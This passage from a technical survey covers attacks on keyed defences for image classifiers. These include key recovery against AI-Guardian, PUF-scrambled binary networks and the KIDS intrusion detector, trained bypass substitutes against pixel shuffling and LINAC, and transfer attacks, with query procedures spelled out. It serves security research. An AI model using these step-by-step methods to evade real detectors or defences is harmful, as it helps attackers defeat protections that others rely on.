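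With FFX the two attacks are very different. Raising an encrypted value by one makes it decrypt to a number unrelated to the original brightness. FFX scrambles all the numbers from 0 to 999, and only 256 of them come from real pixel values, so about three in four altered values would decrypt to a number above 255, which no pixel can have. AprilPyone and Kiya found that the resulting images were visibly distorted and not valid adversarial examples, so they reported no success rate. This rules out one way of using an estimated FFX key, but an attacker can still change the original image directly.

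### A hardware key recovered from accuracy alone

The same kind of search has recovered the secret key from a system designed to protect neural networks from theft. Some low-power devices run binary neural networks, whose weights are all +1 or −1, and store the weights in memory that persists without power, so someone who takes the device apart can read them. To make a stolen copy useless, Rajendran and colleagues proposed scrambling the weights with a key from a physical unclonable function (PUF), a circuit whose output is unique to each chip because it depends on tiny manufacturing differences.

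Their network has three layers of 512 units. The scheme pairs neighbouring columns of each layer's weight matrix, giving 256 pairs per layer, and swaps the columns in a pair if its key bit is 1. With a separate key for each layer, an attacker would have to search 2^768 possible combinations to try them all. Rajendran and colleagues reported that scrambling lowered the network's accuracy on MNIST digits from 96.04% to 52.96%.

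Basak, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Attack on a PUF-based Secure Binary Neural Network*, recovered most of the key without accessing the PUF. They assumed an attacker who has extracted the scrambled weights, knows the network's design and has 5,000 labelled digits. The attacker starts with an all-zero guess, tries both values of the first bit, keeps the one that gives higher accuracy, and moves on to the next bit. One pass takes 512 measurements, and the work grows in proportion to the key's length instead of doubling with every bit.

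The effect of one pair of columns can depend on whether other pairs are in the right order. Basak and colleagues therefore also tried all the combinations of several bits at once. For blocks of G bits, this takes

$$2^G \times \frac{256}{G}$$

measurements, which is 1,024 for blocks of four bits and 8,192 for blocks of eight.

| | One bit at a time | Blocks of 4 | Blocks of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key bits recovered | 85.14% | 85.63% | 86.99% |
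| Accuracy of recovered network | 93.47% | 93.63% | 93.92% |
| Average time | 7.26 minutes | 14.5 minutes | 59.27 minutes |

The original network's accuracy was 96.45%. The attacker had about one bit in seven wrong and still got a network that was nearly as accurate. Many of the wrong bits probably control pairs of columns whose order hardly matters. Larger blocks helped only slightly, and this small gain is uncertain because the figures for blocks of eight come from 10 keys instead of 100.

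This search had an easier start than the one against bit flipping. The scrambled network still classified more than half the digits correctly, so a single bit could make a visible difference. Testing on 5,000 images can also reveal differences far too small to detect with a batch of 128.

Two features of the experiment make the attack look stronger than it may be. Basak and colleagues used the same 256-bit key for all three layers, so each correct bit repaired all three. With separate keys, the attacker would have to find 768 bits, each with a smaller effect. They also compared their result with a network trained from scratch on the same 5,000 digits, which reached only 59% accuracy. Even simple classifiers usually do much better than that with 5,000 MNIST digits, so a thief who only wanted a working digit classifier might not need to recover the key.

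### Keys recovered from a system's answers

Other attackers have recovered secrets by sending a system chosen inputs and studying its outputs. Intrusion detectors, which learn what normal network traffic looks like and flag anything unusual, were among the first targets. To get past one, an attacker has to make malicious traffic look normal. KIDS, a detector introduced in 2010, was designed to prevent this by making both its learned model and its anomaly scores depend on a secret key.

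In *Key-Recovery Attacks on KIDS, a Keyed Anomaly Detection System*, Tapiador, Orfila and colleagues (2015) found that recovering the key was "extremely simple" for an attacker who could send requests and get feedback on them. They gave attacks for two settings, and both took only a small number of queries.

Anagram, another detector, examines short runs of consecutive bytes and was meant to use a secret mask when processing each packet. According to *Randomized anagram revisited*, an attacker who can send chosen inputs for a short time can recover the mask. Evasion is then easier than if there had been no mask, so a keyed defence whose key leaks can be weaker than an unkeyed one.

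AI-Guardian, a defence against adversarial examples published at a leading security conference in 2023, had three secrets. One was a mask M, which marks the pixels to keep. Another was a pattern Z, which replaces the pixels that the mask removes. The last was a permutation P of the class labels. The defended system first computes

$$t(x) = M \cdot x + (1-M)\cdot Z$$

and then classifies the result. Its designers trained the classifier f to label ordinary images correctly, but to give the permuted label for any image that contains the pattern. At the end, the system reverses the permutation to get the true label. The designers published f and kept the three secrets on a server, and they argued that an attacker would have to hack the server to get them.

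Carlini (2023), in *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian*, recovered all three without doing so. His attacker can compute gradients of f and can send images to the defended system and see its score for each class. On MNIST, the attack works as follows:

1. **Mask.** Send an entirely black image, then 784 images that each have one pixel lit. If lighting a pixel leaves every score unchanged, the mask removes that pixel. This takes 785 queries.
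2. **Label permutation.** Use f alone, with no queries. For each pair of classes, take ten PGD steps towards a single perturbation that moves images of the first class into the second. Because of its training, f needs very little encouragement to give an image its permuted label, so the easiest target for each class reveals the permutation.
3. **Pattern.** Start with a guess for Z and adjust it by gradient descent until f, with the recovered mask and permutation, gives the same scores as the defended system. Every query returns ten scores, so about 78 answers are enough to determine 784 pixel values, and the attacker can reuse those from the first step.

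Carlini tested each step on 100 models with different random secrets and recovered the secret every time. On the models that AI-Guardian's designers had released, the complete attack made the classifier choose the attacker's target class 92% of the time and reduced its accuracy to 0%. The attack could change each pixel by up to 0.25 of the brightness range (an L-infinity bound), a standard limit for MNIST. The designers, who had claimed 98% robustness, acknowledged that the attack worked.

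Carlini had suspected the defence because its designers reported that an attacker who could replace the central 90% of an image would still succeed less than 15% of the time. Such a change leaves almost nothing of the original picture, so their attacks must have been failing for some reason other than the strength of the defence. GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model, wrote all of Carlini's attack code from his instructions, but in 2023 a person still had to find the weakness and design the attack.

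These searches and attacks need quite different kinds of access:

| Secret | What the attacker needs | Reported effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LINAC seed | Weights, labelled images | 100,000 guesses | Not found |
| Bit-flipping pattern | Weights, 128 labelled images | 11,280 comparisons | Close enough for 77.76% attack success |
| Binary network's hardware key | Scrambled weights, network design, 5,000 labelled images | About 7 minutes | 85% of the bits |
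| AI-Guardian's mask | The defended system's scores | 785 queries | Exact |
| AI-Guardian's label permutation | Weights of f, images from each class | No queries | Exact |
| AI-Guardian's pattern | Weights of f, the mask and permutation, the defended system's scores | No further queries | Exact |
| KIDS key | Feedback on chosen requests | Few queries | Recovered |
| Anagram mask | Interaction using chosen inputs | A short period | Recovered |

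The threat model for block-wise transformations and LINAC gives the attacker the model's weights but not its outputs under the correct key, which rules out attacks like those on KIDS and AI-Guardian's mask. The block-wise methods depend heavily on withholding these outputs. An attacker who has the weights of a pixel-shuffling classifier and can also see the deployed system's scores can submit an image in which only the first of the 48 values in every block is lit. The shuffle moves that value to one of 48 places, the same in every block, so the classifier receives one of 48 possible images. The attacker runs his own copy on all 48 and finds the one whose scores match. Forty-seven such queries, each lighting a different value, reveal the entire order without a search through the possible keys.

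A similar attack would work against bit flipping. The attacker sets every value to 127, which flipping changes only to 128, and then raises the value at one position in every block to 255. The classifier receives 0 there if the system flips that position and 255 if it doesn't, and the attacker can tell which from the scores. Forty-eight queries, one for each position in a block, reveal the whole pattern.

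An attacker can't isolate part of LINAC's key with a single query in this way, because the encoding of any image depends on all the starting weights. The attacker could treat those weights as unknowns and fit them to the system's answers, as Carlini did with the pattern. But this would take at least 26,900 queries, because there are about 269,000 weights and each query returns ten scores. The attacker would also have to differentiate through 320 steps of fitting without knowing the pixel order.

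## Replacing the secret transformation with a trained substitute

An attacker who has a keyed classifier's weights can train a substitute for the secret transformation and use it to attack the classifier without recovering the key. Rusu and colleagues call this parametric bypass approximation (PBA). The attacker also needs the training loss and a set of labelled images. He never runs the secret transformation or sees the deployed system's outputs, so PBA stays within the threat model for LINAC and the block-wise methods.

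### Training the bypass

The defender chose a transformation and trained a classifier to work with it. The attacker keeps the classifier as it is and trains a transformation to work with it:

1. Freeze the weights of the classifier f, so that nothing in the later steps changes them.
2. Put a small trainable function h in front of f. It takes an ordinary image and returns an array of the shape that f expects.
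3. Pass labelled images through h and then f, and compute the cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers. It is low when f gives the correct label a high probability.
4. Adjust the numbers inside h, written ψ, to reduce this loss, and repeat over the whole dataset many times.
5. Run PGD on h and f together, as if they were one ordinary classifier.
6. Submit the altered image to the real system, which applies the secret transformation with the correct key.

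In symbols, steps 3 and 4 look for

$$\psi^* = \arg\min_{\psi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[L(f(h_\psi(x)),\,y)\big]$$

where D is the labelled dataset. Rusu and colleagues call the trained h followed by f the bypass classifier.

h should learn something about the secret because the defender trained f to minimise this same loss on inputs passed through the real transformation. The real transformation is therefore already close to a solution of the attacker's problem. If the attacker picks a family of functions that contains the real transformation and few other good solutions, training should produce a function that affects f in much the same way as the real transformation.

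PBA replaces the real transformation in both the forward and backward passes, whereas BPDA needs it for the forward pass. Athalye and colleagues found that their attacks became much weaker when they used a fixed stand-in for both passes. A trained substitute has a better chance because it is trained to work with this particular classifier. The attacker doesn't find out until step 6 whether an image that fools the bypass classifier also fools the real one.

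The attacker can run the bypass classifier as often as he likes, so in step 5 he can also use attacks that need no gradient, such as Square, which uses random search.

### Learning from labels

Taran and colleagues considered an attack of this kind in 2018. They assumed that an attacker who couldn't see the output of the secret transformation couldn't train a "bypass" system to estimate the key accurately. They also required the transformation to be independent of the data, so that nobody could learn it from the training images.

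A shuffle is independent of the images, but it affects the weights of a classifier trained on shuffled images. PBA exploits this. If the substitute h puts pixels in different positions from those the classifier f was trained on, f gives wrong labels, and the gradient of the loss shows how to change h. The attacker can therefore train h using labels instead of the secret transformation's hidden output. The attacker doesn't need an accurate estimate of the key, as long as f classifies the outputs of h correctly.

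Hiding the transformation's output is not enough if the weights leak. But PBA doesn't refute Taran and colleagues under their own threat model, in which the attacker doesn't have the weights.

### A two-pixel example

For example, a classifier for two-pixel images might compute the score 3z₁ − z₂ from the transformed pixels z₁ and z₂, and assign an image to class A if the score is at least 1.2. The secret transformation swaps the two pixels.

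The image (0.2, 0.5) belongs to class A. The swap turns it into (0.5, 0.2), which scores 3 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 1.3, so the classifier gets it right. The attacker may change each pixel by up to 0.05 and wants to bring the score below 1.2.

Suppose the attacker ignores the swap. He believes the gradient of the score is (3, −1), so he lowers the first pixel and raises the second, which gives (0.15, 0.55). The system swaps the pixels and computes 3 × 0.55 − 0.15 = 1.5, so the attack has made the classifier more confident in the right answer.

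Now suppose he uses PBA with a substitute that multiplies the first pixel by a and the second by b. The frozen classifier then computes 3ax₁ − bx₂. If he has enough labelled images on both sides of the boundary, only one choice of a and b gives all of them the right labels:

$$h = \begin{pmatrix} -\tfrac{1}{3} & 0 \\ 0 & -3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad f(h(x)) = -x_1 + 3x_2$$

This substitute behaves very differently from a swap, turning (0.2, 0.5) into roughly (−0.07, −1.5), which is not a valid image because brightness cannot be negative. Yet the resulting score is 1.3 and the gradient is (−1, 3), both matching the real system. The attacker follows the gradient to lower the score, raising the first pixel and lowering the second to get (0.25, 0.45). The real system then computes 3 × 0.45 − 0.25 = 1.1, and the image leaves class A.

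The attacker still doesn't know that the secret is a swap, and he couldn't work out the transformed image from his substitute.

### Pixel shuffling

Rusu and colleagues tested PBA on their own version of AprilPyone and Kiya's pixel shuffling, with the recommended 4 by 4 blocks. Shuffling a block is equivalent to multiplying its list of values by a matrix with a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere. Their substitute was one linear layer without offsets, which can represent any matrix. They applied the same layer to every block, started it as the identity (no shuffle) and trained it for 300 epochs, compared with 1,000 for the defended classifier.

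If the layer mixes all 48 colour values in a block, it has 48 × 48 = 2,304 weights. AprilPyone and Kiya's swap search, which failed against shuffling, got a single accuracy figure for each swap, whereas each batch of images in PBA produces a gradient with an entry for every weight. The layer can also split a value between positions, so it can improve gradually.

Starting the substitute as the identity transformation probably helps. Kiya and colleagues' shuffling model did better than guessing on unshuffled images, which suggests that the first gradients contain some useful information.

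The table gives the defended classifier's accuracy in percent under attacks at 8/255 in L-infinity and 0.5 in L2. Its clean accuracy was about 97%. The first three columns of figures show transfer attacks, computed on an ordinary network and on two adversarially trained networks, one for each norm. AutoAttack is a standard package of four attacks that needs no tuning. Multi-targeted PGD targets the wrong classes in turn. The combined rows count only images the classifier got right both before the attack and under all the listed attacks.

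| Attack | Ordinary network | Trained for L-infinity | Trained for L2 | PBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **L-infinity** | | | | |
| AutoAttack | 85.78 | 69.09 | 73.86 | 0.18 |
| Multi-targeted PGD | 78.87 | 56.49 | 27.72 | 0.00 |
| PGD | 69.17 | 39.05 | 31.19 | 0.00 |
| Square | 69.16 | 46.25 | 42.63 | 0.00 |
| Combined | 60.65 | 30.61 | 21.17 | 0.00 |
| **L2** | | | | |
| AutoAttack | 94.14 | 90.02 | 83.35 | 0.02 |
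| Multi-targeted PGD | 93.93 | 92.25 | 77.02 | 0.00 |
| PGD | 92.92 | 87.54 | 77.80 | 0.02 |
| Square | 91.69 | 88.80 | 84.88 | 6.13 |
| Combined | 90.41 | 85.29 | 69.00 | 0.00 |

The best transfer source left 21.17% accuracy under L-infinity attacks and 69.00% under L2 attacks. Transfer attacks alone would therefore have suggested that the defence was fairly robust to L2 attacks, when it has no such robustness. Rusu and colleagues describe PBA as the only known attack within the threat model that defeats the defence completely. The query attacks that AprilPyone and Kiya ran in November 2020 were almost as successful, but they need the system's outputs under the correct key.

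The test may have made the attack easier by using a simpler shuffle than the original defence. Rusu and colleagues write that the key permutes the pixel positions in a block. Read literally, this keeps each pixel's three colour values together and allows only 16! orders, or about 2^44, whereas AprilPyone and Kiya shuffle all 48 values separately. The substitute would have more to learn with the original shuffle, but that version also seems unlikely to resist the attack, because it is still a linear map on the same small block and a 48 by 48 matrix can represent it exactly.

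Rusu and colleagues did not try PBA on the other keyed methods, but similar reasoning suggests that some would also be vulnerable. Bit flipping subtracts some values from 255, so a substitute with one multiplier and one offset for each position (96 numbers for a 4 by 4 block) can represent every possible pattern of flips. The sign reversals in Taran and colleagues' 2019 defence need only one multiplier per coefficient.

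A shuffle of the whole image would be harder to learn. For MNIST, the matrix would have 784 × 784 = 614,656 weights, about eleven for each of the 55,000 images on which Taran and colleagues trained. Some pixels near the edge are black in nearly every digit, so an attacker can learn almost nothing from the labels about where the shuffle moves them.

A smooth substitute can't reproduce FFX's scrambled table, but it might learn to copy the unencrypted half of the values and fill the other positions with typical values, which could be enough for an attack.

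### LINAC

LINAC gives its classifier 256 channels per pixel, so the substitute has to turn three channels into 256. Rusu and colleagues used a single convolutional layer with 3 by 3 filters and an offset for each channel, for a total of 7,168 trainable parameters. They trained it for 100 epochs, a tenth as many as the defended classifier needed. The attacker also skips the encoding, which accounts for about half the computation in the defender's training, so training the substitute takes very roughly a twentieth of the defender's computation.

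The bypass classifier reached 95.35% accuracy on clean test images, and PGD reduced this to 0%. But the images that fooled it often did not fool the LINAC classifier. The table gives the LINAC classifier's accuracy on images that Rusu and colleagues altered using the bypass. Its accuracy on clean images is 93.08%.

| Attack computed on the bypass classifier | L-infinity, 8/255 | L2, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
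| AutoAttack | 68.34 | 73.10 |
| Multi-targeted PGD | 46.75 | 67.85 |
| PGD | 44.05 | 66.93 |
| Square | 48.59 | 74.70 |
| Combined | 35.32 | 61.23 |

These are the lowest combined figures that Rusu and colleagues obtained for any one strategy without the key. Transfer attacks from 23 other networks left 37.04% and 68.41% with all results pooled. PBA did slightly better with one substitute, so it takes much less computation. Its advantage is less uniform than Rusu and colleagues suggest, since three of the eight individual attacks did more damage through the 23 networks. They don't report a figure for PBA and the transfer attacks combined, but in L-infinity it can't be higher than 35.32% and is probably lower.

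AutoAttack is often the strongest of these attacks when run directly on its target, but it was the least successful here in L-infinity. It stops working on an image as soon as one of its four attacks fools the bypass classifier, so some of its images probably only just fool that classifier. PGD keeps increasing the loss after the first error, which leaves more margin for small differences between the bypass classifier and the real system.

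Rusu and colleagues suggest that LINAC mainly hinders L2 attacks, but some of the gap between the norms may reflect the smaller L2 budget. If every one of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image changes by 8/255, the full L∞ budget, the L2 size of the change is about 1.74, nearly three and a half times the L2 budget of 0.5.

### Why the bypass misleads the attacker

A trained substitute can copy the shuffle exactly, but a single convolutional layer can't closely approximate LINAC. Each output of the layer is a weighted sum of the colours in a 3 by 3 patch, while a LINAC activation is a highly nonlinear function of the whole image.

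The classifier's first layer is also a convolution, with 3 by 3 filters in the usual WideResNet design. Two convolutions in a row, with nothing between them, are equivalent to one convolution over 5 by 5 patches. The bypass classifier is therefore close to an ordinary image classifier whose later layers all come from the defended one. These layers help the attacker a great deal. Adversarial examples from a separately trained ordinary network did far less damage, leaving LINAC with more than 80% accuracy in both norms.

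The clean accuracies also show that the bypass is not a close copy. The bypass classifier is 2.27 percentage points more accurate than the defended one, so it must correctly label some images that the defended classifier gets wrong, probably because the convolution keeps fine detail that LINAC discards. The attacker trained h to produce correct labels, which a function can do without sharing the real transformation's mistakes or weak spots.

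A change to the two-pixel example shows how this can happen. Suppose the two pixels add up to 0.7 in every real image. The labels now say nothing about images off that line, and a second substitute fits them perfectly:

$$h = \begin{pmatrix} \tfrac{10}{27} & 0 \\ 0 & -2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad f(h(x)) = \tfrac{10}{9}x_1 + 2x_2$$

On real images, the bypass score and the true score both reach 1.2 where the first pixel is 0.225. Both entries of the bypass score's gradient are positive, so the attacker lowers both pixels and gets (0.15, 0.45). The bypass score falls to 1.07, and the attack appears to have worked. But the true score is 3 × 0.45 − 0.15 = 1.2, so the image stays in class A.

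Real photographs also occupy a small region of the space of possible images, and adversarial perturbations usually move an image out of that region. Training a flexible substitute on labelled photographs does little to determine how it behaves outside the region.

Rusu and colleagues looked for this kind of mismatch by plotting the regions that several classifiers assign to each class around five test images. One axis of each plot followed an adversarial direction computed on an adversarially trained network, and the other followed random noise. LINAC's boundaries looked more complicated than those of the other models and differed between keys. The bypass classifier's boundaries were much smoother, and were closer to the image than LINAC's in some places and further away in others. The sample is small, but the plots are consistent with the attack results.

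The shuffling results are a reason for caution about LINAC's remaining accuracy. The two defences had similar accuracy under L2 transfer attacks from the network trained for that norm, with 69.00% for shuffling and 71.92% for LINAC. A substitute of the right form then reduced shuffling's accuracy to 0%, whereas the only substitute tried against LINAC so far had the wrong form.

### Stand-ins for fitting in other classifiers

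Kim and colleagues studied five classifiers that take as input the weights of implicit representations, which are networks fitted to individual images. Fitting each network took about 5,000 steps, too many to differentiate through at each step of PGD, so they trained fast substitutes to predict the fitted weights from the image.

They compared three kinds of stand-in. One is a hypernetwork, a network whose output is the weights of another network. A simpler one learns to reproduce the fitted weights and also to get the label right, which makes it partly similar to PBA. The last adds training on the derivative. Kim and colleagues change the fitted weights θ by a small amount Δθ, redraw the picture and record how far it has changed, Δx. They then train the stand-in so that

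$$\frac{\partial \hat\theta}{\partial x}\,\Delta x \approx \Delta\theta$$

where the hat marks the stand-in's prediction. If the picture changes by Δx, the predicted weights should change by Δθ. This addresses the weakness in the two-pixel example, where the substitute had the right values on real images and the wrong slope. Kim and colleagues report that giving this term more weight made the attacks consistently stronger without changing clean accuracy.

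Kim and colleagues' main attacker knows the classifier's weights but not the starting weights for the fitting, so he is in nearly the same position as an attacker without LINAC's seed. With the stand-in still in front of the classifier, his attacks reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to between 0.2% and 0.5%. Kim and colleagues also fitted the altered images from the true starting weights and passed the results to the classifier. The table shows the CIFAR-10 accuracies from both tests, in percent.

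| Classifier | Stand-in, clean | Stand-in, attacked | Real fitting, clean | Real fitting, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inr2Vec | 35.1 | 0.5 | 38.3 | 32.7 |
| DWS | 39.6 | 0.4 | 36.6 | 35.0 |
| NFN | 41.5 | 0.2 | 47.6 | 42.1 |
| NFT | 48.9 | 0.2 | 57.8 | 44.6 |
| ScaleGMN | 48.6 | 0.3 | 56.0 | 50.5 |

With real fitting, the attacks lowered accuracy by 1.6 to 13.2 percentage points. They transferred better on MNIST, where the classifiers' accuracy fell from 88.5–99.0% to 21.6–73.8%. On Fashion-MNIST, the classifiers kept at least 58.9% accuracy.

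In their lay summary, Kim and colleagues give only the near-zero result and conclude that these systems "are not safe after all". The stand-in test does show that the classifiers are easy to fool when the fitting is bypassed, as does the 0% result for LINAC's bypass classifier. But the test doesn't show that an attacker without the starting weights could reliably fool the complete system, and on CIFAR-10 such an attacker mostly failed. Even that failure is hard to interpret, because all five classifiers got more than 40% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images wrong.

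Shor and colleagues kept nothing secret from the attacker, who knows the starting point and every detail of the fitting. The only difficulty is computing a useful gradient. One of their attacks shortens the fitting by starting from the values already fitted to the original image and running five more steps on the altered one. The real system runs ten steps from the starting point. On Fashion-MNIST at a budget of 32/256, the shortened attack reduced accuracy from 89.1% to 37%, while differentiating through the full fitting reduced it only to 48% and took about four times as long.

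Another attack avoids the steps altogether by assuming that fitting has reached a minimum of the reconstruction loss ℓ. The gradient with respect to the weights is zero there and has to stay zero as the image changes, which gives

$$\frac{d\theta}{dx} = -\big(\nabla^2_{\theta\theta}\,\ell\big)^{-1}\,\nabla^2_{\theta x}\,\ell$$

This attack uses the same amount of memory however long the fitting lasts, but it was weaker, leaving 69% accuracy in the same test. Shor and colleagues attribute this to real fitting stopping before it reaches a minimum. The attack would probably work poorly against LINAC too, because LINAC deliberately stops fitting early.

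Shor and colleagues' most damaging attack at small budgets was BPDA with the identity used in the backward pass. It reduced accuracy to between 7.6% and 9.5% on MNIST, about the level of guessing, and to around 16% on Fashion-MNIST. Each fitted vector has 512 entries and each picture has 784 pixels, so "identity" must be shorthand for some way of matching the two sizes. They conclude that the classifiers had withstood earlier attacks mainly because the fitting weakens the gradient, but in the abstract on the journal's record of the paper, they still describe the classifiers as "inherently robust".

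Under BPDA, accuracy on MNIST was 9.5% at a perturbation budget of 4/256 and 7.6% at 32/256. This is odd because an eightfold increase in budget normally makes a large difference, and ordinary digit classifiers tend to withstand changes as small as 4/256. Something other than the perturbation may have contributed to the errors, so this result needs an independent check. The AutoAttack results on Fashion-MNIST were more as expected, with accuracy falling from 80.8% at the smallest budget to 5% at the largest.

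Neither Shor and colleagues nor Kim and colleagues attacked LINAC or used a secret seed as a defence. Shor and colleagues' attacks all require running the real fitting, which an attacker cannot do without LINAC's key. Kim and colleagues' attacks do not require this, but they lost most of their effect on CIFAR-10 when the real fitting was restored.

### A closer substitute for LINAC

Rusu and colleagues tried only the single convolution on LINAC. A deeper network that takes in the whole image could represent more of the encoding, but the extra capacity would not necessarily help. In the extreme case, h could be a complete image classifier. It would classify a cat image itself and output a fixed encoding that f always labels "cat". The bypass classifier would then be very accurate, but its gradients would reflect the weaknesses of h rather than those of the defended system.

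A substitute works better for the attacker if it can do what the secret transformation does and little else, as the linear layer did for the shuffle. For LINAC, the obvious candidate is LINAC itself, with the starting weights to be learned. The attacker would begin with random starting weights, encode each training image with the published algorithm, pass the result to the frozen classifier and compute the loss on the label. He would then backpropagate through the fitting to adjust the starting weights. This is still PBA, with h as the whole encoding and ψ as its starting weights, and it needs no outputs from the deployed system.

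Several things favour this attack. The defended classifier does better than guessing under a random key, so training would start with a useful signal, as it did for the shuffle. By the earlier estimate, the computation would also fit in an ordinary graphics card's memory. If the full gradient were unstable, Shor and colleagues' approach of differentiating through a few steps at a time might help.

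There are also good reasons why it might fail. The attacker doesn't know the order in which the small network learns the pixels, and Rusu and colleagues did not measure how much the order affects the encoding. Gradients through 320 steps could be too weak or too erratic to train 269,000 weights. Training could also settle on starting weights that give good labels but differ from the secret ones, and the attack might then mislead the attacker as the convolution did. It would also require far more computation than the convolution, because every training image needs a new encoding in every epoch.

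An easier improvement would be to train several substitutes and look for one perturbation that fools them all. Substitutes that agree on photographs but differ on other inputs would favour different perturbations, and a perturbation that works on all of them is more likely to work on the real system.

Because the algorithm is public, the attacker can rehearse on a LINAC classifier that he trains with a key of his own. He can try out substitutes without using that key, and afterwards apply it to measure how often each attack succeeds. He would then use the best design on the classifier whose key he doesn't have.

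## Hiding the weights too, and the transfer and query attacks that remain

PBA works because the attacker holds the classifier's weights and can train a substitute in front of them. A defender who runs the model on his own server can keep the weights secret along with the key. That rules out PBA and every other attack in which the attacker runs the defended network himself. The attacker can still compute adversarial examples on some other network and hope that they transfer, or send images to the defended system and learn from its outputs.

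### A denoiser that works on scrambled images

Hu, Nalisnick and Welling (2022), in *Adversarial Defense via Image Denoising with Chaotic Encryption*, measured what a defender gains by hiding more of the model. Their defence shuffles the image with a secret key, removes adversarial noise from the shuffled version with a neural network (a U-net), and reverses the shuffle. An ordinary classifier labels the result, so it doesn't have to learn from shuffled images, which is why full shuffling lost so much accuracy.

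The shuffle is a Baker map, whose key is a list of whole numbers that each divide the image's width N and add up to N. The defender cuts the image into vertical strips of those widths, divides each strip of width n into n boxes of N pixels each, and stretches each box into one row of the new image. With a 4 by 4 image and the key (1, 1, 2), the first two columns each become a row. The last two columns split into an upper and a lower 2 by 2 box, and each box becomes a row. Repeating the map scrambles the image further.

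The key is secret throughout, and Hu and colleagues vary what else the attacker lacks. In the "light" setting he has the weights of both the classifier and the denoiser, in the "medium" setting only the classifier's, and in the "dark" setting neither. They attack with gradients from four sources:

1. the classifier alone;
2. the classifier behind a denoiser that the attacker trained on unshuffled images;
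3. the classifier behind a denoiser that he trained with a key of his own;
4. the classifier behind a denoiser with a newly drawn key at every step, using the defender's own denoiser if its weights are public.

The table gives percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 in the dark setting, where the attacker trains his own copy of everything. The perturbation budget is 8/255, and PGD takes 20 steps. Each of the two denoiser rows reports the lowest accuracy across the four gradients.

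| Defence | No attack | Fast gradient sign | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.28 | 47.15 | 7.11 |
| Adversarial training | 84.74 | 72.17 | 70.16 |
| Taran and colleagues, 3 channels | 80.89 | 60.61 | 50.05 |
| Taran and colleagues, 15 channels | 83.94 | 50.03 | 39.05 |
| Denoiser, no shuffle | 93.58 | 81.15 | 62.37 |
| Denoiser with keyed shuffle | 92.43 | 78.96 | 77.87 |

Secret weights alone gave little protection against PGD in the first row, where an attack on a copy that the attacker trained from a different random start left an ordinary classifier with 7.11% accuracy. Hu and colleagues conclude that a private starting seed gives "moderate protection", which fits the result for the one-step attack but hardly fits the one for PGD. The defences in the last two rows both have secret weights but differ in the shuffle, so the key accounts for the gain of about 15 points under PGD. In another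 comparison, the attacker trained his own denoiser, and his attacks did much more damage when he trained it with the defender's true key than with a different key.

The rows for Taran and colleagues are an outside test of the 2019 defence that reverses the signs of wave coefficients. Its designers argued that more channels would make attacks harder. In this test, increasing the number of channels from three to fifteen lowered accuracy under PGD from 50.05% to 39.05%. Hu and colleagues point out that sign reversal barely changes how an image looks, so the attacker's networks end up similar to the defender's. Averaging over more keys probably adds to the problem, since the average depends less on any one key.

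In the other two settings, Hu and colleagues find that accuracy improves as more of the model becomes private. Even with all the weights public, the denoiser mostly beat adversarial training, though adversarial training was tested against an attacker who knew everything. The settings are not perfectly comparable because Hu and colleagues adjusted the shuffle for each. One round of the Baker map was enough with a private denoiser, but with a public one it was vulnerable to the random-key attack, so they used two rounds, which slightly reduced clean accuracy.

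Hiding the denoiser's weights also prevents an attacker from finding the key by brute force when images are small. A 32 by 32 image allows only about 47 million Baker keys. Hu and colleagues say that an attacker is very unlikely to hit on the right one by chance, but with the weights he could try them all. He could check each guess without labels, because the cleaned picture should closely resemble the input under the correct key. At 1,000 images a second, the whole search would take about 13 hours. The search is impractical for larger images, since a 64 by 64 image already allows 3.8 × 10^15 keys.

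### Selecting features with a secret seed

A key can also decide which measurements a classifier uses. This idea comes from image forensics, where an analyst tries to detect whether a picture has been resized, filtered or otherwise altered, and a forger tries to avoid detection. *Secure Detection of Image Manipulation by means of Random Feature Selection* (Chen, Tondi and colleagues, 2018) trains the detector on a random subset of the usual features. The forger doesn't know the subset, so he attacks a detector that uses all the features. The paper proves that random selection makes the detector much more secure with a negligible loss of accuracy, and confirms this on two kinds of manipulation. The proof relies on simplifying assumptions, as a later paper from the same line of work acknowledges.

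*Effectiveness of random deep feature selection for securing image manipulation detectors* (Barni, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2019) applies the method to neural networks. A trained convolutional network turns each image into a list of 1,728 or 3,200 features, depending on the network's design. The key determines which few features are kept, and the analyst trains a new final classifier on those alone. The attacker sees the original network but doesn't know that the analyst has replaced its last layers.

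The table shows one network's accuracy in percent at detecting resized images, averaged over 50 random selections. The attacks are PGD, L-BFGS (which looks for the smallest change that causes an error), and a repeated version of the fast gradient sign method. All three fooled the original network at least 98% of the time.

| Features kept | No attack | PGD | Repeated fast gradient sign | L-BFGS |
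|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91.0 | 69.9 | 61.6 | 65.6 |
| 10 | 95.0 | 68.0 | 55.7 | 62.0 |
| 30 | 97.0 | 58.5 | 43.4 | 48.8 |
| 200 | 97.8 | 31.0 | 13.7 | 17.4 |
| All 1,728 | 98.0 | 31.5 | 0.6 | 20.3 |

Keeping ten features lowers ordinary accuracy by three points and raises accuracy under attack by between 36 and 55 points. An attacker cannot feasibly guess the subset, because there are about 2^86 ways to choose ten features from 1,728.

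However, the key was often unnecessary. In the bottom row, the analyst uses every feature and only retrains the last layers, on part of the original training data. Accuracy under PGD was still 91.8% on a task involving contrast enhancement. Barni and colleagues therefore describe the randomisation as needed only where attacks would otherwise transfer.

The attacks were also weak. The repeated sign attack stops as soon as it fools the original network, and the attackers then chose the version with the least distortion. In many cases, the typical change was about a quarter of one brightness level out of 255. An attacker who suspected a hidden subset would push further past the decision boundary and try to move all the features at once. The figures therefore measure how well the defence works against an attacker who doesn't know about it.

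### Transfer attacks on LINAC

The forger in those tests made a transfer attack, which requires neither the key nor the weights of the defended system. Rusu and colleagues tried the same approach on LINAC with much stronger attacks and five kinds of source. The table gives LINAC's accuracy in percent under the same four attacks combined, at 8/255 in L-infinity and 0.5 in L2. Its clean accuracy is 93.08%.

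| Networks used to compute the attack | Number | L-infinity | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 1 | 81.91 | 86.06 |
| Adversarially trained for L-infinity | 1 | 54.97 | 79.42 |
| Adversarially trained for L2 | 1 | 39.20 | 71.92 |
| LINAC with the attacker's own keys | 10 | 75.64 | 83.48 |
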